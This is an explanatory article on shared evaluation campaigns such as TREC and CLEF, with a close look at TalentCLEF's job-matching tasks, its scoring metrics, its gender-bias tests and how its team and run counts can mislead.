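# Shared evaluation campaigns such as CLEF and TalentCLEF: what their tasks, team counts and submitted runs can show

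## How a shared evaluation campaign works

In a shared evaluation campaign, also called a shared task, many research teams attempt the same task on the same data, and the organisers score every team's output in the same way. The format is common in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that produced search engines, and in neighbouring fields that deal with text, speech and images. Two of the longest-running series are the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has held since 1992, and the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum (CLEF), which began in Europe in 2000. Both run every year and divide into themed groups of tasks, which TREC calls tracks and CLEF calls labs.

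Each track or lab ends with a table of teams and scores. How much readers can infer from it about a system's quality depends on the data the organisers chose months earlier, the people who decided which answers were correct, and the formula used to calculate the scores. Most of these choices follow a pattern that dates from the 1960s.

### From Cranfield to TREC

The pattern comes from the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues tested which indexing languages (the vocabularies librarians use to describe documents) made documents easiest to find. *TREC* (Voorhees, 2007) reports that the findings were highly controversial and that the field now remembers the tests mainly for their procedure. Cleverdon's group compared indexing methods using only a fixed set of 1,400 documents and a fixed set of 225 requests.

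Researchers call such a package a test collection. It consists of a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries, and relevance judgments, which record which documents count as correct answers to each query. Most campaigns use the term "query", but TREC uses "topic" to distinguish a person's need for information from the few words that person types into a search box. Once a test collection exists, researchers can run experiments without users. They run a system on each query and check the ranked documents it returns against the judgments.

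This makes experiments easy to run and lets the experimenter change one part of a system while keeping everything else fixed. However, Voorhees points out in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of slides for CLEF's 2001 workshop, that the method reduces relevance to topical similarity, so a document counts if it is about the right subject. A page that repeats what the user just read, or that the user can't understand, scores as well as a helpful one. Voorhees argued in 2007 that a system must do well on this abstract task to serve real searchers, but that doing well on it is not sufficient.

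By 1990 many researchers were dissatisfied with the method. Groups made no concerted effort to use the same data or measures, and the collections were so small that operators of commercial search systems doubted that the findings would hold at scale. In 1991 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked NIST to build a large test collection for Tipster, a DARPA project on text technology. NIST also offered to run a workshop around the collection, and that workshop became TREC.

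The first TREC conference, in 1992, had 2 gigabytes of text and 50 topics and was open to groups without DARPA money, according to NIST's *A Brief History of TREC*. It set two tasks. In ad hoc retrieval, systems search a fixed set of documents for each new question. In routing, they check new documents against a fixed question, as a news clipping service does. TREC's standard ad hoc collections later grew to between 800,000 and a million documents. That is too many to read for every topic, so assessors judge only the documents that the submitted systems ranked near the top, a method TREC calls pooling.

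### CLEF

TREC had a track for cross-language retrieval, where the question is in one language and the documents are in another. The track started in 1997 and, according to Braschler and Peters (2001) in *The CLEF Campaign*, became independent in 2000, when its coordination moved to Europe. It moved because the organisers felt that Europe suited multilingual work better than the United States did, according to Ferro (2019) in *What Happened in CLEF... For a While?*. Braschler (2000) announced that TREC planned to turn to Asian languages.

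In *First Results of the Cross-Language Evaluation Forum*, Peters (2001) reports that twenty groups, eight from North America and twelve from Europe, took part in the first independent campaign. They submitted 90 runs for four tasks by the deadline of 1 July. A run is the output of one system configuration for all the queries. The main task covered newspaper articles in English, French, German and Italian. A team could pose its queries in any one of eight European languages and had to return a single ranked list that merged results from all four collection languages.

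CLEF originally stood for Cross-Language Evaluation Forum. During its first decade it extended its tasks from text to images and speech. In 2010 it took its present name, added a peer-reviewed conference, and put more weight on handling different kinds of source together, such as the Web, social media and news streams. No national institute backs it. Universities bid to host each year's meeting, a steering committee maintains continuity, and a non-profit association has supported the series since 2013. Volunteers propose and run the labs, according to the *Preface* (2025) to that year's working notes. The CLEF name on a result therefore means that chairs reviewed the lab's plan and that the lab kept to a common calendar. Each lab chooses its own data, judging methods and scoring rules, which can differ a lot between labs.

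### One campaign year

CLEF 2026 met in Jena in September 2026. Its *Call for Lab Proposals* required a plan of three to four pages by mid-July 2025, fourteen months earlier. Proposers had to describe the tasks, the data, the evaluation measures and how they would obtain relevance judgments, and to give evidence that each task could attract enough teams. Organisers of a returning lab also had to report how many participants and runs each task had drawn before, and to argue that another edition was worth holding. Organisers therefore need participation counts to get their lab renewed, which is easy to miss in a published overview.

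CLEF 2025 received 20 lab proposals, of which reviewers accepted 14 (Carrillo-de-Albornoz, Faggioli and colleagues, 2025, *Report on the 16th Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum*). Thirteen of these labs had run before. The new one was TalentCLEF, which covers job titles and skills for use in recruitment and personnel work. In 2026 all 14 labs returned and two others joined them, bringing the total to 16. The two were FinMMEval, which tests financial language models, and HIPE, in which systems work out from historical texts who was where and when. TREC 2026 had seven tracks. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) requires every current track to apply again and compete with new proposals.

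After acceptance, the organisers advertise and open registration. *CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß) gives the full 2026 calendar for CheckThat!, a CLEF lab on fact-checking. The calendar follows the usual order, with registration opening in November 2025. Registering commits a team to very little. NIST's *TREC Lingo*, a guide for newcomers, describes TREC registration as essential but non-binding, and the TREC office deletes registrations that never lead to a submission. The number of registered teams can therefore far exceed the number that submit anything. Registration gives teams access to the data, on conditions. Teams at CLEF 2026, for example, agreed to use the data only for the campaign and not to redistribute it.

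CheckThat! released sample material in December and its training data between December and February. In this development stage, teams build and tune their systems on example inputs that come with the right answers. The test set, which comes without answers, followed on 24 April 2026, and runs were due by the end of 7 May. At TREC, teams typically have two to three weeks between the release of the test set and the deadline for runs.

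Because this interval is short, a team has to build most of its system before it sees the test queries. It also cannot compute its own score on them before the deadline, because it does not have the answers. These limits give only partial protection, since a team can still read the test queries and adjust its system by hand during the fortnight.

Teams then submit their runs, often several each, one for each configuration they want to compare. In a TREC track, a run might hold the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for every topic. Scoring can begin at once if the organisers prepared the answers in advance, but it takes longer if human assessors judge documents drawn from the submitted runs. NIST's *Call for Participation* for TREC 2026 listed most run deadlines between June and August and gave 30 September as the estimated date for returning judgments and scores.

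Each team then writes a system paper explaining what it built. For CheckThat!, the papers were due on 28 May, reviews on 27 June and final versions on 6 July. CLEF reviews these papers before publication. TREC's equivalents, called notebook papers, are not peer reviewed, and NIST treats them like unreviewed working papers. A results table usually shows little more than a team name, a run label and a score, so the system paper is often the only place to find out whether two runs used different methods or only different sizes of language model.

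Each campaign year ends with a workshop. CLEF 2025, in Madrid, had a record 254 attendees, 40 of them remote. Organisers present the overall results in plenary sessions, and teams discuss their systems in their lab's sessions. NIST says there is no such thing as winning TREC and forbids participants from using their results in advertising or recruiting, while TalentCLEF planned an awards ceremony with diplomas for its best teams.

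### Average precision and NDCG

Scoring turns a ranked list into a number. TREC's free scoring program, trec_eval, reports about 85 different measures for a single run, by Voorhees's 2007 count. Most of the common measures build on two older ones. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the system returned.

Average precision combines the two for one query. It is the sum of the precision values at each correct item in the ranked list, divided by the number of correct items that exist, including any the system missed. Suppose a query has three correct items and a system places them at ranks 1, 3 and 6.

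| Rank of correct item | Correct items so far | Precision at that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. If the system had never returned the third correct item, that item's term would be zero and the score would be 0.56. Positions near the top affect the score most. If the first correct item moves from rank 1 to rank 2, the score drops by 0.17, while moving the last one from rank 6 to rank 4 adds only 0.08.

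Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of these scores over all queries. If the system above gets 0.25 on a second query, its MAP over the two is 0.49. Each query has equal weight, whether it has one correct item or several hundred. A system that scored 0.49 on both queries would have the same MAP, despite performing more consistently.

Average precision treats every item as simply right or wrong. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) allows degrees. The judges give each item a gain, say 2 for a fully relevant document, 1 for a partly relevant one and 0 for the rest. The scorer divides each gain by a discount that grows with rank, the base-2 logarithm of the rank plus one, and adds up the results:

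DCG = sum over ranks i of gain(i) / log2(i + 1)

The discounts at ranks 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1.58 and 2. If fully relevant, partly relevant and irrelevant items have gains of 2, 1 and 0, a list in the order partly relevant, irrelevant, fully relevant has a total of 1/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 2.00. The best possible order gives 2/1 + 1/1.58 + 0/2 = 2.63. NDCG is the ratio of the two, 2.00 / 2.63 = 0.76. Swapping the two relevant items raises NDCG to 0.95 but leaves average precision at 0.83, because average precision counts both items as equally relevant.

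A widely used variant of NDCG replaces each gain g with 2^g − 1, which widens the gaps between grades. Under that rule the original list scores 0.69 instead of 0.76. Labs also differ in how far down the list they count, so two campaigns can both report "NDCG" but calculate it differently.

### Why a score belongs to its collection

Scores from different test collections are hard to compare, even when they are calculated with the same formula. The earlier list had correct items at ranks 1, 3 and 6. If a more generous judge also accepted the item at rank 2, the query would have four correct items and the average precision would rise to (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/6) / 4 = 0.92, with no change to the system. Harder queries or more near-miss documents would change the score just as easily.

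NIST's *Cranfield Tradition*, a teaching slide, states that absolute scores are not meaningful and that results are comparable only within the same collection, with even a subset counting as a different collection. A rise in MAP from 0.35 last year to 0.40 this year is therefore no evidence of progress if the organisers changed the queries in between, as they do in most campaigns. The same slide notes that assessors disagree with one another enough that a human searcher could expect roughly 65% precision at 65% recall, so even people could not reach a perfect 1.0.

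One way to measure progress across years is to run old and new systems on the same collection. The developers of SMART, a retrieval system from Cornell University, kept a frozen copy of the version they entered in each of the first eight TRECs, then ran all eight versions on all eight collections. On every collection the later versions did much better, with scores about twice those of the earliest. Because each comparison used a single collection, easier topics cannot explain the gain. The experiment covers only one group's software, but Voorhees argues that it represents the whole field because SMART's results tracked those of other participants each year. That is reasonable for the 1990s, but the experiment is hard to repeat because few teams keep their old systems in working order.

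Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Score standardization for inter-collection comparison of retrieval systems*, proposed a statistical method for comparing scores across test collections. For each query, they take the average and spread of the scores from a group of reference systems, then express a new system's score as its distance from that average, measured in units of that spread. This adjusts for hard queries, which lower the reference systems' scores too. The adjusted score still depends on the choice of reference systems, so a system well above a weak group can get the same adjusted score as one well above a strong group.

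### Campaigns and benchmarks that one group publishes

A research group can also publish a benchmark on its own. It assembles a dataset, runs some systems on it, publishes a table of results and invites others to improve on them. The data may have the same three parts as a test collection, and the scoring formulas may be the same. The benchmark differs from a shared campaign in who ran the systems and what they knew when they ran them.

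In a shared evaluation campaign, each team tunes its own system and submits its output before it can see the answers, and the organisers do the scoring. In a paper by a single group, the authors usually run every system themselves, including competing systems they may not know how to set up well, and the answers are often online with the questions. The campaign's comparison is therefore fairer to the entrants, but it is biased because it covers only the systems that teams choose to enter. A method may be missing because it performs badly or because nobody who knew it had time to take part, and a poor score may come from a student team's first attempt at a good idea.

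TREC also archives every submitted run under the name of the organisation that sent it, so that others can analyse all the runs, not only the best ones. The archive includes weak runs, which a single group would probably leave out.

After the campaign, NIST releases the topics and judgments, and anyone can use them to score a new system. A researcher who already has the judgments can try fifty configurations and report the best. The resulting score uses the same judgments and formula as the official table, but it no longer comes from a blind test. Listing it alongside the original runs gives the newer system an advantage that the table does not show.

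## TalentCLEF: what its tasks measure

TalentCLEF, a lab on job titles and skills, joined CLEF in 2025 and has held two editions. Its top scores rose sharply from the first to the second, but the organisers changed the data and one of the metrics in between, so the rise is weak evidence that systems improved. Avature, a company that sells recruitment software, runs the lab with researchers at UNED, a Spanish university. TechWolf, a Belgian company that analyses workforce skills, joined the organisers in 2026. Each edition had two tasks. In all four, the query is a job, and the system ranks a fixed set of job titles, skills or résumés.

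### Job titles and skills in 2025

The main task of 2025 simulated a search for candidates by job title. A system received the title of an advertised job and had to rank a list of applicants' job titles, with those that fit the job at the top. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers started from a database of real job offers and applications. They grouped similar offers into clusters and sampled from different clusters to cover many industries. For each offer, they took a fixed number of applicants and extracted each one's most recent job title and a broad list of skills. The offer's title became a query, and the applicants' titles became the items to rank.

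Annotators first cleaned the job titles, for example by shortening "CLOSED - Clinical Trial Manager - Remote" to "Clinical Trial Manager". They left spelling mistakes in because real recruitment data has them. The organisers took an application as a first sign that a person fitted the job, and annotators then judged each applicant's title against the title of the offer. This often took research, because a title such as "OAE Evaluator" might refer to someone who tests hearing or someone who assesses educational qualifications.

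Reviewers then checked the judgments to align the annotators' criteria and correct excessive matching. They changed 28.4% of the initial matches, most of which came from a single annotator. Without these changes to the answer key, every team would have a different score, and systems that matched items much as that annotator did would have benefited.

Professional linguists translated the finished English set into Spanish, German and Chinese. The English test set had 116 queries and 769 titles, with about 33 correct titles per query. The Spanish set was larger, with 191 queries and 1,231 titles, because many occupations have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "enfermero" and "enfermera" for a nurse. An occupation with two forms therefore counts twice in the Spanish average. All four language sets also use the same jobs and judgments, so a good score in all of them is weaker evidence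 than a good score on several unrelated sets.

Teams tuned their systems on development data that probably had a different origin from the test data. García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, machine-translated an older public English dataset into Spanish and German. Their sets are exactly the same size as TalentCLEF's development sets, with 185 queries and 4,661 titles in Spanish and 203 queries and 4,729 titles in German. The English development queries are tidy titles such as "nanny" and "loan officer", while the test queries include "Field Representative II, Field Services Support". Rodriguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2025), in *A Two-Stage Multilingual Job Title Matching System*, report that their system did much worse on the test data than on the development data. The 2025 score partly measures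 how well a system tuned on tidy titles handles messy ones.

The official score was MAP, averaged over English, Spanish and German. The team AlexU-NLP came first with 0.534, ahead of TechWolf with 0.517 and pjmathematician with 0.515. The organisers' baseline scored 0.360. A MAP of 0.534 means, roughly, that when a reader going down the list reaches a correct title, a little over half of the titles so far are correct. Systems lose credit for every correct title they rank low, down to the thirty-third, so MAP covers more of the list than would matter to a recruiter who reads only the first ten titles.

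The skill task also used job titles as queries, but the items were skills of the kind a recruiter might list in a job advert. The organisers extracted skills automatically from applicants' documents, kept the 7,493 that appeared at least 90 times, and mapped them by hand to ESCO, the European Union's classification of occupations and skills. Four annotators used ESCO as a reference to mark which skills were relevant to each title, and reviewers edited about a third of the test annotations. TalentCLEF's *Description of the Corpus* for 2025 describes the annotators as domain experts, while Gasco and colleagues describe the skill annotators as linguists whose work an expert reviewed.

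On 125 test titles and 1,986 skills, the best MAP was 0.360, against 0.196 for the baseline. The baseline had also scored 0.360 on the title task. The skill task had about 102 correct answers per query, and a system must rank nearly all of them near the top to score well. The task uses ESCO as its reference, and the training data also came from ESCO. The runner-up, moali, added ESCO's skill descriptions to its training. A high score therefore partly reflects agreement with one classification of what each occupation involves.

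### Résumés and skills in 2026

For the second edition, the organisers replaced job titles with whole documents. In *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026*, Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2026) argue that matching people to jobs involves much more information than a title, and that LLMs can now process that information in context. Systems had to rank résumés by how well each candidate suited a given job description.

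Real résumés contain personal data, so the organisers generated both the résumés and the job descriptions. To guide the generation, they used statistics on which skills go with which jobs, taken from real résumés and job descriptions in an internal database. According to TalentCLEF's *Description of the Corpus* for 2026, they generated the documents in English and reviewed them by hand, and human experts then decided whether each résumé suited each job, yes or no. An LLM translated the set into Spanish, and people checked the translation.

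The test set had 40 job descriptions and 476 résumés in each language. The development set had 10 job descriptions and 472 résumés. There was no training set, but teams could use any outside data. In *TalentCLEF at CLEF2026*, Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2026) had originally planned for 300 résumés, 500 test titles in the skill task (the final number was 125), and MAP as the official metric for both tasks.

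The team classum won with a MAP of 0.7140, against 0.3828 for the baseline. Its system extracted the skills and tasks in each job description and résumé and built comparable profiles from them. It then compared the profiles using several embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. LLMs also scored and reordered groups of candidates, and the system merged all these rankings into one. QTPride came second with 0.6632 and also used an LLM to turn each document into structured fields before comparing them.

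For the skill task, the organisers kept the 125 job titles of the 2025 test set but enlarged the set of skills from 1,986 to 5,358. They extended the relevance judgments using semantic techniques, human checks and an LLM judge, and the average number of correct skills per title rose from 102 to 184. They also graded each correct skill as core or contextual. A core skill is required for the job whoever the employer is, such as writing code for a software engineer. A contextual skill, such as mobile app development, depends on the employer or project.

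Because the judgments were now graded, the organisers changed the official metric from MAP to NDCG, with a gain of 2 for a core skill and 1 for a contextual one. The task's name includes "skill type classification", but the official score only measures ranking, so a system that puts core skills first does well even if it never labels a skill as core. The organisers also report a binary NDCG, which gives both grades the same gain. classum won here too, scoring 0.8068 on the graded version against the baseline's 0.6204.

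| Task | Test queries | Items to rank | Metric | Baseline | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 job titles | 116 (English) | 769 (English) | MAP, mean of three languages | 0.360 | 0.534 |
| 2025 skills | 125 | 1,986 | MAP | 0.196 | 0.360 |
| 2026 résumés | 40 per language | 476 per language | MAP, mean of two languages | 0.3828 | 0.7140 |
| 2026 skills | 125 | 5,358 | graded NDCG | 0.6204 | 0.8068 |

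### Why the higher 2026 scores do not measure progress

The best MAP in the main task rose from 0.534 in 2025 to 0.714 in 2026, while the baseline hardly moved. A weak system can get similar scores on two tasks even when the second gives a strong system much more to work with, so the stable baseline doesn't show that the tasks were about equally hard or that the best systems improved. In 2025, systems compared pairs of job titles, which contain only a handful of words. In 2026, they compared job descriptions with résumés, which include duties, skills, seniority and work history, and a system that can use this information gains a lot from it. The 2026 documents were also synthetic, while the 2025 titles kept the noise of real applications.

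Some of the rise may be real, because the 2026 entrants used newer language models, and classum's system included several released after the 2025 campaign. The two tables don't show how much of the rise is due to newer models rather than the change of task, because no system appears in both under the same conditions.

The metric alone accounts for a large part of the difference in the skill task, although that task looks like a better case for comparison because its queries stayed the same. Average precision falls close to zero for a bad ranking, but NDCG does not, because its discount grows so slowly that an item at rank 5,000 still earns about 8% of what it would earn at rank 1. For a title with 184 correct skills out of 5,358, a random ranking has an expected average precision of about 0.04 and, if the scorer counts the whole list, an expected binary NDCG of about 0.53.

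On the binary version of the 2026 score, the baseline got 0.6634, about 0.13 above a random shuffle, and the winner, classum, got 0.8340, about 0.30 above the shuffle. These margins are a better guide to the systems than the raw scores, but they still cannot be compared with the 2025 MAP of 0.360, because the item set and the judgments also changed. Every team that entered the skill task in 2025 had already worked with the 125 test titles used in 2026.

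A proper comparison would run the 2025 systems on the 2026 data, as the SMART group did with its old versions at TREC. This is partly possible, because the organisers host both editions on Codabench, a website for running competitions, and keep the scoring open after the deadline. TechWolf also released its 2025 model, JobBERT-V3. In 2026 two teams, classum and qwerity, used it for the résumé task and scored 0.7140 and 0.5066. Each combined it with other models, so the scores don't measure how JobBERT-V3 would do alone.

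### Rank-biased overlap and grammatical gender

In Spanish or German, a job title usually shows the gender of the person who holds it. A system that ranks jobs or candidates differently for "abogado" and "abogada", the masculine and feminine words for lawyer, could treat men and women with the same occupation differently. TalentCLEF's organisers test for this by running the system on each gendered form and comparing the two rankings with rank-biased overlap (RBO), a similarity measure that Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in 2010. RBO needs no relevance judgments.

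In the version that García-Sardiña and colleagues give, the scorer goes down both lists together. At each depth d it counts how many items the two top-d lists share, divides by d, and finally takes the average over all k depths:

RBO = (1/k) × sum over depths d from 1 to k of (shared items in the top d) / d

Suppose a system returns A, B, C, D for the masculine title. If it returns B, A, C, D for the feminine title, the overlaps at the four depths are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the RBO is 0.75. If it returns A, B, D, C instead, the overlaps are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1, and the RBO is 0.92. A swap at the top lowers the score more because an item at rank 1 is counted at every depth.

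A score of 1 means identical lists. In this test both lists usually contain the same items, so even opposite orderings score above 0. Under the formula, a long list and its reverse score about 0.31. The paper gives 0.5 as the lowest possible score, but that is correct only for lists of two or three items. Two unrelated orderings of the same long list average about 0.5, so an RBO of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds on a scale from 0 to 1.

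In an example from García-Sardiña and colleagues, one widely used multilingual model returned mostly types of lawyer for "abogado", and only two of its top 20 titles contained words for "associate" or "assistant". For "abogada", eight of the top 20 contained words such as "assistant", "associate" or "intern". A woman who used such a system to look for work would see more junior jobs. Of the five models the researchers tested, the one with the highest average RBO was also the worst at ranking, with a MAP of 0.338 against 0.390 for the best. The researchers therefore warn that RBO cannot replace an evaluation of quality.

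The 2025 campaign had an extreme case of this. Rodriguez and colleagues, entering as team Ixa from the University of the Basque Country, scored a perfect 1.000 on RBO in both Spanish and German. But their MAP over the two languages was 0.171, the lowest in the table and about half the baseline's 0.336.

The perfect score came from using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's LLM, to translate every Spanish and German title into English. "Vicepresidente" and "Vicepresidenta" both become "Vice President", so the rest of the team's system received the same input for both and produced the same list.

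The low MAP came from the later steps. English titles, which needed no translation, scored only 0.199. The system matched each title to ESCO occupations and kept only candidates that shared an occupation code with the query. Rodriguez and colleagues show that the resulting list for "reliability engineer" included a computational engineering student and a technical writer, because the system had given them the same code. An LLM then removed titles it considered unrelated and ranked the rest, and the team cut long lists to 80 items. German queries had about 65 correct titles each, and every one that these steps removed lowered the MAP.

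Translation did not damage the rankings, since the same system scored 0.173 in Spanish and 0.169 in German with it, compared with 0.122 and 0.110 without it. Another team, NLPnorth, also reached an RBO of 1.000 and had a MAP of 0.469 over the two languages, so a system can be both stable and fairly good. But RBO alone does not distinguish such a system from a useless one, because a program that returned the same fixed list for every query would also score 1.000.

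The organisers offered an award for what TalentCLEF's *Evaluation info* calls the best bias-controlled model. They ordered their table of gender results by MAP, which put Ixa last, and listed RBO beside it. In their conclusions, however, they described identical output for masculine and feminine titles as "genuinely fair predictions".

In 2026 Gasco and colleagues created pairs of synthetic records that differed only in gender-marked details such as names and job titles. The baseline had an average RBO of 0.7854, and classum had the highest, 0.9904. Gasco and colleagues suggest that classum's use of skill and task profiles reduced the influence of names and gendered titles. But they note that no top system reported a component designed to reduce bias, and that pretrained models may still carry biases from their training data. They were more careful than a year earlier, concluding that the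 results show robustness to these particular variants and not "a comprehensive demonstration of fairness".

Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) at Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers, give reasons for such caution in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. They built a similar test from pairs of profiles that differ only in grammatical gender, and point out that it misses indirect signals such as career gaps and wider stereotypes about occupations. A system that marks down every résumé with a two-year break would treat both profiles in each pair alike and get a perfect RBO, but it would still disadvantage women if they take such breaks more often than men.

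### What a high score says about hiring

classum's 0.7140 means that, for 40 invented vacancies in each language, its ordering of invented résumés agreed fairly well with the judgments of the experts who marked each one as suitable or not. Nobody in the test was hired, so the score cannot show whether the system finds people who would do the job well. In 2025 the distance from hiring was greater still, since annotators judged only whether one job title matched another.

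Annotators also differ about what counts as suitable. At Malt, three people independently scored the same 80 project-freelancer pairs on a six-point scale. Jouanneau and colleagues found that two raters agreed on about 81% of pairs about whether the freelancer was relevant at all. If TalentCLEF's experts differ as much, part of the gap between 0.71 and a perfect score comes from disagreement that no system could remove. A system could also raise its score by matching these experts' habits without becoming more useful to another employer.

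All 40 vacancies share the same 476 résumés, which the organisers chose to cover many industries and occupations. For any one vacancy, most of the résumés probably belong to people in other lines of work, and a system earns much of its score by ranking them low. A recruiter usually starts with people who applied for the job, most of whom are at least somewhat qualified. The hard part is choosing between the plausible ones, and a single MAP score does not show how well a system does that.

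TalentCLEF's résumés are also synthetic. When Malt compared its own generated profiles with real ones from its platform, the generated profiles were longer but more uniform, with fewer paragraphs and a smaller vocabulary (22,000 distinct words against 33,000). TalentCLEF's documents come from a different process and may have other flaws. They were generated using statistics on which skills go with which jobs, and the best systems worked by extracting and comparing skills. These systems might lose some of their lead on real résumés, which leave skills out or exaggerate them.

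Some evidence supports the use of synthetic data. Malt tested an embedding model on real historical matches between projects and freelancers. Its NDCG over the top ten results was 0.42 without further training, 0.54 after training on synthetic data and 0.57 after training on real data. Synthetic profiles evidently carry much of the information that matters for matching. But the experiment used synthetic data only for training, so it does not show that systems ranked on synthetic résumés would rank the same way on real ones.

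TalentCLEF also lets teams use outside data, so readers of its results tables cannot fully separate the effect of a technique from that of the data behind it. Decorte, De Lange and Van Hautte (2025), who made TechWolf's entry, trained their model on 21 million job titles. TechWolf's data is largely private, so another team could not have repeated the work at the time. AlexU-NLP still finished 0.017 ahead of TechWolf without such data. In 2026 the team Skillberg.app trained with a private graph of links between jobs and skills and came fourth in the résumé task.

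Companies also help run the test. Avature staff designed the tasks, and the 2026 documents are based on statistics from an internal database, so the jobs in the test reflect what that database covers. TechWolf entered in 2025 while one of its scientists, Jens-Joris Decorte, sat on the lab's scientific committee. *Brief Overview of TalentCLEF 2025* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) describes the committee's role as publicising the lab. In 2026 Decorte and two colleagues were among the organisers, and TechWolf does not appear in the results tables.

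These overlaps are common in a small field, where the same firms have the data and the expertise. They mean that companies with products in this market helped decide what counts as a good match, though they do not show that anyone gained an unfair advantage. Apart from TechWolf, few companies entered in 2025, and the organisers suggested that firms may be reluctant to have their systems compared in public. An employer therefore cannot assume that the table includes the products on sale.

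## TalentCLEF: registered teams, submitting teams and runs

TalentCLEF's organisers, Gasco and colleagues, report 76 registered teams and more than 280 submissions in their 2025 overview of the first edition. In a shorter report for the same conference, they give 15 teams and 280 runs, counting only the teams in the results tables.

In their plan for the 2026 edition, Gasco and colleagues wrote that the first had "attracted 76 teams and generated 280 system submissions", without saying that the 76 were registered teams. At least 50 of them never submitted a run for official scoring, but a reader would reasonably conclude from this wording that all 76 built systems and submitted three or four runs each.

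### From registration to the results table

For the job-title task of 2025, 66 teams registered, 16 submitted at least one run during the evaluation phase, and 12 appear in the results table. For the skill task, the figures were 68, 10 and 8. Registrations for the two tasks total 134, so 58 of the 76 registered teams must have signed up for both. The two results tables have 20 entries in total, and five teams appear in both, which gives the 15 teams of the shorter report.

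Sixteen teams submitted to the job-title task, so at least one team outside the 15 contributed to the 280 runs. If the 15 had submitted all 280, they would have averaged about 19 runs each, but the rules allowed each team only nine official runs across the two tasks.

The 2026 campaign was larger by most counts. According to that year's overview by Gasco and colleagues, 113 teams registered, 29 submitted at least one run, and 17 wrote system papers. For the résumé task, 91 teams registered and 21 submitted. The organisers list 12 teams in the official benchmark, but the main table ranks 11 because one had valid runs only on the development set and has no score.

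| Task | Registered teams | Submitting teams | Ranked teams | Runs, development and test | Test runs allowed per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 job titles | 66 | 16 | 12 | 196 | 6 |
| 2025 skills | 68 | 10 | 8 | 84 | 3 |
| 2026 résumés | 91 | 21 | 11 | 384 | 5 |
| 2026 skills | 101 | 15 | 9 | 43 | 3 |

TalentCLEF's growth between its two editions depends on what is counted. Registrations rose by about half, from 76 to 113, while the number of teams in the benchmark rose from 15 to 17. In the second edition, the main task had five more submitting teams but one fewer ranked team than in the first.

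In 2026 a team had to submit a paper to enter the official benchmark. The organisers list 17 different teams across the two tasks, matching the 17 system papers, so 12 of the 29 submitting teams are missing from the benchmark. TalentCLEF's timetable put the official results on 7 May and the paper deadline on 30 May, so a team could see its score before deciding whether to write a paper.

Teams with poor scores may have been less willing to write a paper, though this is an inference. If so, the tables overstate how well a typical entry did. Every team in the two main tables of 2026 beat the organisers' baseline, whereas in 2025 three of the 12 teams in the job-title table only matched it or fell below it. Better systems could also explain the change, and a weak score does not always stop a team from publishing, as the Basque team Ixa published its paper in 2025 despite finishing last. The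 scores of the teams missing from the tables would settle the question.

### Development runs and test runs

The run totals combine development runs, which are trials, with test runs, which are official entries. Under TalentCLEF's 2026 rules, each team could upload any number of development runs, but at most five test runs for the résumé task and three for the skill task.

At most 105 of the 384 runs in the résumé task were official test runs, because each of the 21 teams could submit no more than five. At least 279 runs, or 73%, were therefore development runs. These figures hold only if the website enforced the limit and the organisers left out uploads made after the deadline, when scoring stayed open. There may have been as few as 21 test runs, one for each team.

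In 2025 each team could submit up to six test runs for the job-title task, according to TalentCLEF (2025). The sixteen teams could therefore have made at most 96 test runs, so at least 100 of the 196 runs were development runs. For the skill task, ten teams could submit three test runs each, or 30 in total, so at least 54 of the 84 runs were development runs. Across both tasks, at least 154 of the 280 runs in the organisers' shorter report were development runs.

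The calculation gives no result for the 2026 skill task, because 15 teams could have made 45 test runs and the total was only 43. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of teams submitting to the skill task rose from 10 to 15, but the number of runs fell from 84 to 43.

One likely reason is that teams did not have to upload anything during development, because they could compute scores on their own computers with the organisers' published scoring script. The website's total leaves out experiments scored this way, so a team that tried 200 configurations and uploaded two would add only two to it.

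Readers also can't tell from a total how many runs each team submitted. The *Track* page of BBDC, a data contest at the University of Bremen, lists the number of uploads beside each group's score. In January 2026, seven groups had made 180 uploads, 144 of which came from three groups. A group with a single upload was in fourth place, ahead of one with 46. TalentCLEF's 384 runs may have been spread just as unevenly, in which case the total mostly depends on how many runs a few teams chose to submit.

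### What other campaigns counted in 2026

*StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of dropout for a shared task on Arabic social media. Systems in this task decide whether a tweet is for or against a given topic, or neither. The paper reports 80 registrations and 30 submitting teams. Of the 30, 11 entered only the first of two tracks, two entered only the second, and 17 entered both, so the first track had 28 teams and the second had 19.

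The organisers then checked the entries before publishing the ranking. They removed those from unregistered participants, from teams that had labelled the test tweets by hand, and from teams that had repeatedly probed the leaderboard to work out the hidden answers. This reduced the two fields to 21 and 13 teams.

Probing works because each score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a leaderboard shows accuracy, and a team resubmits a run with one tweet's label changed. The first track had 352 test tweets, so accuracy rises by 1/352, or about 0.003, if the new label is correct and falls by the same amount if the old one was. If accuracy doesn't change, the answer must be the third label. One extra upload per tweet would reveal the whole answer key, which is a good reason to limit test runs.

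The boundary is not always obvious. The team JLShen, which won the first track, used the leaderboard's metrics to work out how often its system had mistaken neutral tweets for opinions, and adjusted its output accordingly. The team learned something from the scores that it could not have learned from the data, but it recovered only totals, not the answers to particular tweets, and the organisers kept it in the ranking.

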